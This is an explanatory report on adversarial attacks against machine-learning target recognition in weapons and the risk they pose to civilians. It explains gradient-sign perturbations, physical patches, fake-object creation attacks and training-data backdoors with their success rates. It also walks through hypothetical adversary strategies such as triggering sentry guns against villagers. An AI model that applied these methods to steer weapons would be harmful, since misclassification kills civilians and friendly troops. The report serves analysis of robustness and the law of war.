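# Adversarial examples in military target recognition and the risk to civilians

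## What is an adversarial example, and how does a machine recognise a target?

Automatic target recognition software finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "tank" or "truck". Armed forces apply it to images from ordinary cameras, infrared cameras and radar. Much of the newer software uses machine learning. Developers adjust a model on thousands of labelled pictures until its outputs match the labels, instead of writing rules for what a tank looks like. An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed to make such a model give a wrong output. The best-known ones are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice, but a pattern painted on a vehicle can count too.

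If a weapon, or the officer who directs it, relies on a model's label, anyone who can control the label has some control over the weapon. An adversary (the party that tries to deceive the system) might use this control to hide a real target, which is the subject of most of the research. An adversary might also make the system report an enemy target to the deployer (the party that uses the system) where there is only a bus, a friendly vehicle or an empty field. This second error endangers civilians most directly. Yu and Chopra, in *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note from the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, argue that people must understand how sensitive these models are to small disturbances before trusting them with life-or-death decisions.

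### From sensor to decision

Suppose a drone with an infrared camera flies over a road where a pickup truck is driving. The camera turns the heat it receives into a grid of numbers, one per pixel, and at long range the truck may cover only a few pixels. According to the survey *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, has brought rapid progress in detecting such small targets in both civilian and military fields.

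*Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on target recognition, describes the basic design as two components in series. A detector scans the frame for anything that stands out from the background. A classifier then processes each candidate, rejects the clutter and assigns a class to the rest. Some newer networks do both in one pass. The software may also receive the aircraft's position, a terrain map or a laser range. It outputs a location in the image and on the map, one or more class labels, and a score for each label. The labels usually go from general to specific, such as "vehicle", then "tank", then "T-72", a Soviet-designed tank.

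For the pickup, the classifier might return 0.62 for "military truck" and 0.35 for "civilian pickup". According to the textbook chapter, reading these scores as probabilities often depends on assuming that every class is equally common and that the training data resemble what the sensor will meet. The classes are far from equally common on a civilian road, so a score of 0.62 does not mean that 62 of every 100 objects with that score are military trucks.

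The deployer next sets a threshold, a minimum score for reporting an object as a target. A false positive is a civilian, a friendly unit or an empty scene that the system labels as an enemy target. A false negative is a real enemy target that the system misses or labels as something else. Engineers measure the two with a probability of detection and a probability of false alarm:

$$P_d = \frac{\text{correct detections}}{\text{real targets}}, \qquad P_{FA} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{opportunities for a false alarm}}$$

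The share of false negatives is then $1 - P_d$. In an invented example, 10 military trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles use the road in a day. At a threshold of 0.5, the system correctly reports 9 of the military trucks and wrongly reports 50 of the civilian vehicles. When the deployer raises the threshold to 0.9, the system reports 6 military trucks and 5 civilian vehicles. The higher threshold reduces false positives from 50 to 5 but increases missed targets from 1 to 4. Only one civilian vehicle in 200 now sets off an alert, but 5 of the 11 alerts are still for civilian vehicles because these far outnumber the military trucks.

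A plot of $P_d$ against $P_{FA}$ over all thresholds is the system's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It shows the system's performance on one set of test data. According to the textbook chapter, a threshold chosen on that set is not guaranteed to give the same error rates on new data.

The number of false alarms also depends on how the testers define one. If a military truck is a target, they must decide whether detecting an equivalent civilian truck is a correct detection or a false alarm. One remedy the chapter offers is a "don't care" class, whose members don't affect the score. This is convenient for comparing products, but a system could then achieve an excellent false-alarm rate in a test that ignored the vehicles civilians would be driving. A buyer therefore needs to know which objects the testers put in that class.

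In video, a tracker links the detections from frame to frame. This helps against flicker, where a label appears once and vanishes, but much less when the cause of the error stays in view. According to the chapter, a single rock can produce 30 false alarms per second. Because those alarms share a cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty.

What happens next depends on the weapon. In *aided* target recognition, the software draws an operator's attention to the object, and the operator decides. But the operator may not see the same data as the software. In the chapter's example, the software receives 14 bits per pixel at 120 frames a second, while the operator watches 8-bit video at 30 frames a second with graphics laid over it. A very fine disturbance could therefore, in principle, reach the classifier without showing on the screen.

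The alternative is automatic engagement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Such a weapon fires when sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of vehicle. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that these weapons need not use artificial intelligence and that mines fit the definition. Militaries typically use these systems against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC is concerned that these constraints are loosening.

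### Object class and legal status

Every class in this chain is based on something a sensor can register, such as shape, heat or movement, but the law of war classifies the same people and objects on other grounds. Its rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between combatants and civilians, and between military objectives and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from direct attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) traces this exception to the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions.

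A model can learn to recognise a person from pictures, but whether that person is a civilian depends on what they are doing and in what circumstances. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a police officer, a farmer guarding his animals, or a soldier in the act of surrendering, and as a rule only the first is a lawful target. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, argues that detecting a firearm is not enough to make its holder a valid target, even together with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. Engineers have sometimes treated carrying a weapon as enough for identification, which is a sensible engineering test but a poor legal one. The textbook chapter mentions a programme called Dismount Identification Friend or Foe, which counted people on foot as "identified" once the system had determined that they carried large weapons rather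 than timber or farm tools.

Vehicles raise the same difficulty. Enemy forces and NATO members may both field the T-72, so a correct type label does not show whose tank it is. A pickup becomes a military objective through its use, for example if fighters are moving ammunition in it. The ICRC considers the cues for such use too dependent on context to fit a generalised target profile. People are even harder to classify because their status can change shortly before a strike.

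Even without an adversary, a system can therefore label every object correctly while its user attacks someone whom the law protects. Adversarial examples cause an error at an earlier step, when the system assigns a class to the object. If the deployer has decided in advance that a certain class counts as a target, misclassifying an object into that class is enough to produce a wrong target.

### How an adversarial example works

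*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an adversary has designed to make a machine-learning system produce erroneous outputs. This definition does not require the change to be invisible, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) calls that supposed requirement a common misunderstanding. The latter paper adds that an example is adversarial if the model makes a mistake, even if humans would judge the input the same way.

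Much of the research nevertheless covers only small changes, because they are easy to measure and do not change the object's true class. Usually, no pixel may change by more than some small amount $\epsilon$. Carlini and colleagues concede that this is a highly limited picture of real threats, but they think a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks.

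A quick way to find such a change comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. During training, a loss function $J$ measures how far the model's output lies from the correct label $y_{\text{true}}$, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and works out, for each pixel of the image $x$, whether making it brighter or darker would push the loss up. This is the gradient of $J$ with respect to $x$, and a computer can obtain it for all pixels in a single backward pass through the network. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

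$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y_{\text{true}})\big)$$

That is the fast gradient sign method in its untargeted form. It drives the output away from the right label and gives the attacker no say over which wrong label takes its place. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong label, $y_{\text{target}}$. The attacker puts that label into the loss and reverses the sign, so that the image moves towards it:

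$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y_{\text{target}})\big)$$

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) apply the targeted version in many small steps and clip the pixel values after each one to keep the total change within $\epsilon$. They stress that none of these methods is certain to work on a given image.

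The choice between the two formulas matters for civilians. Kurakin and colleagues observed that untargeted attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many finely divided classes, can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. The military equivalent would be a system that reports a delivery van as a minibus. An adversary who wants a false positive, such as a bus reported as an armoured carrier, will usually need a targeted attack. The difference between the two attacks is smaller when the list of classes is short, because few of the possible wrong labels for a civilian vehicle are then non-military.

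A high confidence threshold may not prevent a misclassification either. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked one type of network trained on handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Handwritten digits are very different from tanks, and a change of 0.25 is visible, but the result shows that a network can give a wrong answer a very high confidence score.

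The simplest model that behaves this way is a linear one, which multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products to give a score $s$. Take an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and let a positive score mean "military vehicle" and a negative one "civilian vehicle". The weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. A civilian truck scores −0.8, a correct decision with a margin of 0.8. The attacker now changes each pixel by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so that every change pushes the score the same way:

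$$\Delta s = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} |w_i| = 0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 1.0$$

The score rises from −0.8 to +0.2, so the system now classifies the truck as a military vehicle. In an ordinary 8-bit image, each pixel has changed by about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white. Reversing the signs of these changes would lower a real military vehicle's score from +0.8 to −0.2, and the system would fail to recognise it.

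Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect on the score, because the effects of the individual pixel changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has the magnitude 0.01 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves by coordinating all 10,000 changes. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a general formula for linear classifiers: changing each pixel by $2|s| / \sum_i |w_i|$ in the right direction turns a score $s$ into $-s$. For the truck, this change is 0.016 per pixel, and half of it, 0.008, brings the score to zero.

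Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how far this example explains their failures. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found significant non-linear behaviour even close to the original image, with more of it in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. So the example is safest as an illustration of how small changes can add up. The gradient sign method works on many deep networks whichever explanation is right.

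The formula also applies only if the attacker can change the pixels directly. An adversary on the ground has to change the scene instead, with patterns that still work at different distances and viewing angles, such as those on a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle. Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, came closer to this for radar. To train sturdier classifiers, they applied the gradient sign method to the simulated radar echo, before software turned it into an image. In their simulations of simple shapes such as cones and cylinders, the smallest change that altered a basic classifier's output averaged about 2% of the magnitude of the image.

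### What the attacker has to know

Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. An attack with complete knowledge of the model is called a white-box attack, and one without access to its internals is called a black-box attack. In the black-box settings that Carlini and colleagues describe, an attacker may be able to submit a limited number of images and see the scores, may see only the final label, or may have only the training data.

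An enemy will not normally have a copy of the deployer's software, though weapons are sometimes captured. Designers of recognition systems have allowed for this, and the textbook chapter lists a command that makes the system unusable upon capture. Without a captured copy, the adversary can train a substitute model on similar data, build an adversarial example on the substitute, and hope that it also works on the real system. When a manipulation designed on one model succeeds against another, this is called transfer. Some suitable data are public. The US Army's night-vision directorate has produced a database of infrared and visible video, released for developing recognition algorithms, that shows military and civilian vehicles at ranges from 1 to 5 kilometres.

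An adversarial example built to fool one model will sometimes fool another. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their digit-recognition network directly, it misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. It misclassified 40.9% of images built on a second network, which they had trained to resist such attacks. An attacker can improve the odds by designing against several models at once. Elsayed and colleagues cite work in which an example that fools five models is more likely to fool an arbitrary sixth. All these figures come from models that share a task and a set of classes. An adversary who has to guess which classes and which sensor the enemy's system uses is at a disadvantage.

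### Errors without an adversary

Recognition systems also fail when nobody is trying to deceive them. Some of these failures are ordinary errors, which a model makes even on data like its training data. A larger share can come from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use.

In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) measured such a shift with the Army's infrared database. They trained a detector on two military vehicles (a T-72 tank and an armoured vehicle) and two civilian ones (a pickup and an SUV) at ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 kilometres. Its mean average precision, a score that rises with the share of objects found and falls with wrong detections, was 99.6% on new images from those ranges. At 3.0 kilometres, 500 metres beyond the farthest training range, the score fell to 37.7%. It was highest for the tank, at 62.2%,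 and lowest for the pickup, at 16.3%.

Precision is more relevant to the risk to civilians. The paper's printed formula for it is garbled, but if precision has its usual meaning, the share of detections that are correct, about three in ten of the detections labelled "T-72" at 3 kilometres were wrong. A wrong "T-72" could be another vehicle or a patch of hot ground. The vehicles appeared smaller and the desert around them looked different, but no adversary had altered the images.

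A single false positive can look the same whatever its cause, but the causes call for different tests. A large enough trial under realistic conditions will estimate the rate of ordinary error. Trials at more ranges and in more kinds of weather and terrain can reveal failures caused by distribution shift. Deliberate manipulation has no fixed rate, because the adversary searches for the rare input on which the model fails and then supplies it. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an adversary who searches for it may find it directly.

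In war, all of these occur together. An earlier version of the Red Cross paper, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), lists hacking, spoofing, deceptive countermeasures and unforeseen interactions with the surroundings among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. An adversary may also corrupt a model's training data long before any battle, which researchers call poisoning. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which causes a chosen error when a chosen trigger appears in front of the sensor. Until then, the model can pass every ordinary test.

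## How can a harmless object be made to look like a military target?

Researchers have produced false positives in four ways. They have given an object a surface that a model mislabels from most angles, placed a printed pattern in a scene, made a detector report an object where there was none, and corrupted a model's training data. Nearly all published experiments used everyday objects such as toasters and stop signs. The researchers also usually had a full copy of the model they were attacking, which an enemy would rarely have.

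### Objects that keep a false label as the view changes

An attacker can use the gradient to alter a single photograph, but the alteration usually stops working when the camera moves. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this by searching for a surface pattern that works well on average over many simulated views, a method they called expectation over transformation.

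Let $x$ be the object's original surface colouring, $x'$ the altered colouring, and $t$ one way of photographing the object, with a certain rotation, distance, lighting and amount of camera noise. The classifier then receives the picture $t(x')$. The attacker looks for the colouring that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

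The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the chosen wrong label, averaged over the set of views $T$. The second term measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. The program can't average over every possible view, so it draws a batch of views at random (40 in the three-dimensional experiments), adjusts the colouring to raise the average for that batch, and repeats.

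Because of the logarithm, one bad angle lowers the average sharply. Suppose pattern A gives the false label a probability of 0.99 from three views and 0.01 from a fourth, while pattern B gives it 0.60 from all four. Pattern A has the higher plain average, 0.745 against 0.60. But its average logarithm is lower, −1.16 against −0.51, so the search would favour pattern B, which works from all four views.

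Athalye and colleagues first tried this in simulation on ten digital objects, including a car, a taxi and a barrel, with 20 randomly chosen false labels for each. On average, the classifier gave the chosen label in 83.4% of the simulated views, though the rate varied widely between objects. The team then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, whose randomly chosen labels were "rifle" and "espresso", and photographed each 100 times from many sides. The classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of the photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16%, and recognised a turtle in 2%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59%, gave it another wrong label in 31%, and recognised a baseball in 10%. The classifier had correctly labelled prints of the same objects with ordinary surfaces.

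A news item from the team's laboratory, MIT CSAIL's *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, claims that the network misread both objects in this way "no matter what angle" it saw them from. That overstates the result, since the network did not label the turtle a rifle in 18 of the 100 photographs of it. The 82% rate also covers only the viewpoints the team chose by walking around the turtle and moving it. The method is not guaranteed to work outside the range of views the attacker simulated, and widening that range generally requires a more visible change to the surface.

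In another respect, 82% may be too low. When the classifier's label was not "rifle", the most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle". A military system that groups detailed labels into broad ones such as "armed person" might count some of those errors as hits.

### Patches that dominate a scene

To use the turtle method, the attacker has to resurface the object that the system will mislabel. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, left the objects in the scene alone and added a printed sticker. They adapted the same averaging method, but they also averaged over background images and over positions in the image:

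$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here $A$ rotates or resizes the patch $p$ according to $t$ and pastes it into the background image $x$ at the location $l$. The attacker therefore does not need to know what else the camera will see. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a sticker of the patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still there.

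The sticker does not have to resemble a toaster. Brown and colleagues made one version look like a tie-dyed peace sign, and it kept much of its effect. For comparison, they pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster into the test images, and it changed the label far less often than the sticker did. They attribute this to the training photographs, which often show several things but carry only one label, so the network learns to find the most prominent item. The sticker contains the features of a toaster in a more concentrated form than a real toaster does.

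A patch has to fill a fair share of the picture to work. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a survey, reports success rates of around 89% to 95% for digitally inserted patches that cover 10% of the image. Brown and colleagues also photographed a printed patch with a commercial image-recognition app it was not designed for. The patch sometimes fooled the app, but only when it took up a significant fraction of the image. A sticker on a roof would fill a tiny fraction of a picture taken by a drone several kilometres away. But an expert can design a patch once and share the file, and others can then print it without any expertise.

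### Objects that are not there

The models in these experiments give one label to a whole picture. A system that searches a landscape needs an object detector, which in this research is a network that draws boxes around objects and labels each box. Brown and colleagues expected that their patch would make a detector report a toaster but would not affect its results for the rest of the picture. According to *DPatch* (2018), the original patch did not fool Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that examines about 20,000 regions of an image before deciding what they contain. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) had already reported that altered road signs did not fool two standard detectors, though they had fooled a classifier given a cropped picture of the sign.

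*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes what it calls a creation attack, which makes a detector report an object that does not exist. The detector, YOLO v2, divides the picture into 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each, 1,805 in all. Each box has a confidence that it contains an object and a probability for each of 80 classes. The researchers set it to report a box if the product of the confidence and the highest class probability was at least 0.1. A pattern on a blank wall therefore has to raise both numbers. The researchers first raised a box's confidence to 0.2, then raised its probability of "stop sign" until it passed 0.5, which brings the product to 0.1.

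They stuck several copies of the pattern on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed from within 10 feet (about 3 metres). YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. Eykholt and colleagues called these results preliminary. The false stop signs were more sensitive to sticker size, surroundings and camera movement than the team's attempts to hide a real sign, which they had spent much more time on. The threshold of 0.1 was also lower than the default of 0.25 that the paper gives for YOLO v2, and a stricter setting would probably have removed some of the false signs.

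Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, got more reliable results against the newer YOLO v3 with a single poster, 60 centimetres square. On a cloudy day, the detector reported a stop sign in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, even from 60 degrees to the side. From straight ahead, the rate stayed above 80% out to 25 metres. On a sunny day, reflections made the rate drop quickly beyond 15 metres. When the team filmed the poster from a car moving at about 6 and 30 kilometres per hour, the false sign appeared in 63% to 81% of frames. They also made posters for "person" and "traffic light", but give no success rates for those.

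Zhao and colleagues also used stickers to hide a real stop sign from the detector. Hiding worked better from far away, in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres against 70% at 10 to 15 metres, because the detector already has trouble with distant signs. A false sign works better close up, where the camera can pick up the printed features. Moving closer is the natural way to check a doubtful target, but in these tests it would have made the false label more consistent, at least over the last 25 metres.

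To hide an object, the attacker must suppress every detection box that might cover it, but can do so by either lowering the box's confidence score or changing its class. To create a false detection, the attacker must get both the confidence and the class right, but only in a single box. Neither is clearly easier in theory, and success rates in the driving tests were similar (60% to 75% for hiding).

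A more sensitive detector is also harder to hide an object from and easier to fool with a false one. When Zhao and colleagues tested their videos on Mask R-CNN, a detector they had not designed the patterns for, it reported the false stop sign in 56% of the outdoor frames, while the hiding attack succeeded in only about 9%. They suggest that this detector is very sensitive to stop signs, which would explain both results. If the same holds for military software, tuning a system to miss as few tanks as possible will also make it easier for an adversary to cause false detections of tanks.

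Changing the label of a real object is closer to the case of a bus reported as an armoured carrier. It can raise both the false-positive and the false-negative rate, according to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024). *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022) tested a printed patch on two toy cars that YOLO had correctly detected as cars. The patch succeeded in 95.9% of cases, against 3.7% for a patch of random pixels of the same size and shape. With the patch on the car's boot, success fell to 83%, and the share of double detections rose from 7.5% to 20.8%. A double detection would give an attentive operator a hint that something was wrong. The toy-car test does not show whether the patch would work on a real vehicle at long range, and *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead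 Object Detection Models* (2022) found printed patches "entirely ineffective" in overhead images of a desert.

An attacker who can alter the image data itself can do much more. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) describes digital attacks that let an attacker hide all objects, fabricate false ones, or change an object's label, for example from "stop sign" to "umbrella". *TOG* (2020) sets out the mathematics. Its fabrication attack reverses the sign of the detector's training loss, so each step moves the output away from the normal detections until the detector returns many false objects. The attacker must already have access to the link between the camera and the model, and someone with that access may have simpler ways to cause harm.

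### Errors planted during training

Poisoning requires access at a much earlier stage. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) assume an attacker who publishes a doctored set of training images but never touches the training process. The attacker pastes a small trigger, a 9-by-9-pixel chessboard pattern, into 10% of the images and adds a false annotation around each trigger marking it as a person. An unsuspecting developer then trains the detector as usual, and the model learns to detect the chessboard as a person.

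Across two detectors and two image collections, the corrupted models detected a person at the trigger in 95% to 98% of cases. Their average confidence was above 0.95, so even a strict threshold would have let most of these false detections through. On clean images, the models performed almost as well as uncorrupted ones. The attack also succeeded in 98.7% of cases when the target class was "sheep", so the result did not depend on "person" being a common class in the data.

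A developer who checks the annotations might notice people labeled where there are none. The attack in *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) avoids this by leaving every label correct. The attacker places a trigger pattern in the middle of real objects of the desired class, such as people, and the model learns to associate the pattern with that class. When the pattern later appears alone, the model falsely detects an object of that class around it.

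Chan and colleagues pasted their triggers into test images digitally, so the pattern always looked the same, whereas in front of a real camera it would be larger, smaller or tilted. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) showed how much a trigger's position and size matter for a newer type of detector. They trained a model with triggers in the top left corner, then moved the trigger to 144 positions across the image. For triggers of 10 to 40 pixels, the average success rate was about 4%. A trigger 50 pixels wide worked in 76% or 87% of cases at its original place and size, depending on how the researchers inserted it, but worked less well when they resized it.

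Their remedy resembles what Athalye and colleagues did with the turtle, except that the variation goes into the victim's training data. Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from several angles and pasted it into the training images at many sizes and positions, so that the model would respond to it anywhere. They report that the mug worked better than earlier triggers for six attack aims, including creating false objects. An everyday object is easy to carry past a checkpoint. But people who have never heard of the attack might also carry the same object into view, and a backdoor of this kind could then mark civilians as targets even if no one was trying to trigger it then.

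Developers usually download a base model that someone else has trained on a large collection of pictures, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of their own. If an armed force builds the software for several types of drone on one corrupted base model, all of them could carry the backdoor. To test whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor, Chan and colleagues trained detectors on a poisoned version of COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and fine-tuned them on clean pictures from a different collection. The detectors still reported a person at the trigger in 92% to 94% of cases.

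Backdoors that change the label of a real object were much less effective after fine-tuning, with success rates of 14% to 18%. Chan and colleagues explain that a model only needs to retain the trigger to report a false person, but to label a car as a person it must combine the trigger with the features of a car, which shift during fine-tuning. This matters for civilians because the backdoor that survived best makes the model report people who are not there.

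A shared backdoor also undermines the common safeguard of checking one drone's report against another's. A second report of a target adds real evidence when the two drones run independently developed software, but systems that descend from the same corrupted base model will tend to make the same mistake at the same trigger, so their agreement adds very little. An adversarial patch designed against one drone would likewise work on every other drone that runs the same model.

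This result may not carry over to military systems, because both collections in the experiment contain ordinary colour photographs and include "person" as a class. A military developer might retrain the model on infrared images with a different list of classes. A printed chessboard may not show up in infrared, and a trigger that the model has linked to "person" doesn't automatically become a trigger for "tank". Chan and colleagues did not test such a large change.

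### What the attacker needs

| Method | Knowledge of the model | Access | Control over the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered object (Athalye and colleagues) | Full copy | The object's surface | Chosen label in 82% (turtle) and 59% (baseball) of photographs |
| Patch (Brown and colleagues) | Full copy, or several similar models | A visible spot in the scene, large in the picture | One chosen label for the whole picture |
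| False detection (Eykholt and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues) | Full copy for the best results | A wall or poster near the camera | Chosen class in 25–79% of frames in early tests, over 98% at best |
| Backdoor (Chan and colleagues) | None of the finished model | Training data or base model, then a trigger in the scene | Chosen class in 95–98% of cases, 92–94% after fine-tuning |

The main obstacle for the three methods that work through the scene is that the attacker needs to know the model. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* concludes that physical attacks generally transfer poorly to unknown models. However, some of the patches in *APRICOT* (2019), a collection of photographs of printed patches in real surroundings, also fooled detectors they were not designed for. Transfer was uneven in the poster tests. Outdoors, the YOLO v3 poster produced a false stop sign in 48% of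 frames on Faster R-CNN and in 8% on SSD, another detector. Indoors, the rate on SSD was zero. An adversary who cannot test a pattern against the real system would not know which of these results to expect.

A backdoor removes that uncertainty, and the attacker needs neither gradients nor a copy of the finished model. But the attacker has to reach the training data or the base model months or years before the attack, and must guess that the deployer will use it. Someone also still has to get the trigger in front of the sensor.

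### Why a chosen label is harder to obtain than any error

To cause any error at all, an attacker only has to push the image into the nearest wrong class. To obtain a chosen error, the attacker has to reach one particular class, which may be much farther away. With the linear model from the previous section, extended to several classes, the distance is easy to calculate. Let $s_c$ be the score of the correct class and $s_j$ the score of a wrong one, and let $w_{c,i}$ and $w_{j,i}$ be the weights that the two classes give to pixel $i$. The smallest change per pixel that brings class $j$ level with the correct class is

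$$\epsilon_j = \frac{s_c - s_j}{\sum_i |w_{c,i} - w_{j,i}|}$$

An attacker who accepts any error can pick the class with the smallest $\epsilon_j$, but one who wants a specific class needs a perturbation of that class's $\epsilon_j$, and possibly a larger one if a third class overtakes it as the perturbation grows.

Suppose a model scores a pickup 5.0 as "civilian pickup", 4.5 as "minibus" and 2.0 as "military truck", and the sum in the denominator is 100 for both wrong classes. Changing the label to "minibus" takes a change of just over 0.005 per pixel, while changing it to "military truck" takes just over 0.03, six times as much. In an 8-bit image, that is about 8 brightness steps instead of just over one. The difference between causing any error and causing this specific one is smaller if the attacker can choose a vehicle that the model already scores high as "military truck".

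With the printed objects, too, it was easier to cause an error than to produce a chosen label. The classifier mislabelled the turtle in 98% of photographs but gave the chosen label in 82%. For the baseball, the figures were 90% and 59%. Brown and colleagues note that other researchers had fooled a classifier on most of its test images by changing one pixel in each, while a patch that produces a chosen label on any background has to be far larger. But the single-pixel attack was also easier in other ways, because it used tiny pictures, a known model and a separate solution for every image.

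Backdoors are the exception, because the attacker writes the chosen label into the training data and the model learns it during the developer's own training. Chan and colleagues found that their backdoor triggers hid real people in only 55% to 80% of cases, well below the rate at which they created false ones.

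## Who could be endangered, and what would the attacker gain?

An adversary's reason for fooling a recognition system affects who gets hurt. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, sorts the possibilities from a lawyer's point of view. He assumes that the adversary wants a military advantage, which leaves out, for example, a racist who corrupts a weapon so that it kills members of a minority. Kwik describes five strategies: making the system fire on its own side, fire on civilians, waste its fire on anything at all, overlook the adversary's forces, or become generally less accurate. Almost all the cases in this literature are hypothetical, which leaves open how realistic they are.

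### Turning a system on its own side

An adversary could corrupt the training data of an autonomous weapon so that it labels the deployer's tanks as enemy tanks and fires on its own side, which Kwik calls a military false positive. If a person has to approve each strike, the adversary could instead distort the information on that person's screen until they approve an attack on their own compound. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, warns NATO that an autonomous weapon might misidentify friendly combat vehicles as enemy ones. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, also name friendly fire as a possible result of manipulated inputs.

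The victims are the deployer's soldiers and any civilians near them. The adversary destroys the deployer's equipment without using its own ammunition. An accidental misidentification can do the same damage. Leys writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that American Patriot air-defence batteries mistook American or British jets for hostile targets three times during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He treats these as false alarms, not as the result of deception.

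This strategy requires the adversary to control how the deployer's vehicles look to the system. Because the adversary can't easily paint patterns on those vehicles, tampering with the training data is more plausible. But if the weapon always mislabelled friendly tanks, the deployer would notice in the first exercise. Kwik therefore thinks the adversary would probably need a backdoor, at least if it also wants the weapon to ignore its own soldiers. With a backdoor, the error appears only when the adversary shows the trigger.

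According to *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, the trigger must either be rare in the system's normal surroundings, so that users don't notice something is wrong, or be an ordinary thing that is present only when the adversary wants the error. To cause friendly fire, the adversary would have to get such a trigger onto or beside the deployer's vehicles during a battle.

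### Directing fire at civilians

In Kwik's best-known example, the adversary hands out ordinary-looking bags at a village market. The bags carry a pattern that briefly fools a turret guarding a nearby perimeter, and the turret shoots the villagers. Kwik tells a longer version in *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), a post for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point. A vendor in an occupied town gives away turtle figurines, modelled on the 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle. The occupier's sentry guns kill dozens of people carrying the figurines home. The occupier withdraws all the guns, and its investigators conclude only weeks later that the enemy had printed the turtles and smuggled them in.

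Kwik calls this strategy a civilian false positive. He points out that weaker parties in war have often attacked civilians to split an alliance or wear down public support for the other side. If the deployer's own weapon kills them, the outrage is likely to be greater. The deployer may have to retire a whole fleet of systems that otherwise work well, and in a counter-insurgency it may turn the local population against itself.

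All of this depends on people blaming the deployer. In the turtle story, the guns are gone before the truth comes out. If someone had noticed that same afternoon that every victim was holding a figurine, much of the anger might have fallen on whoever supplied the figurines. So the adversary has to keep its role secret until the deployer has reacted.

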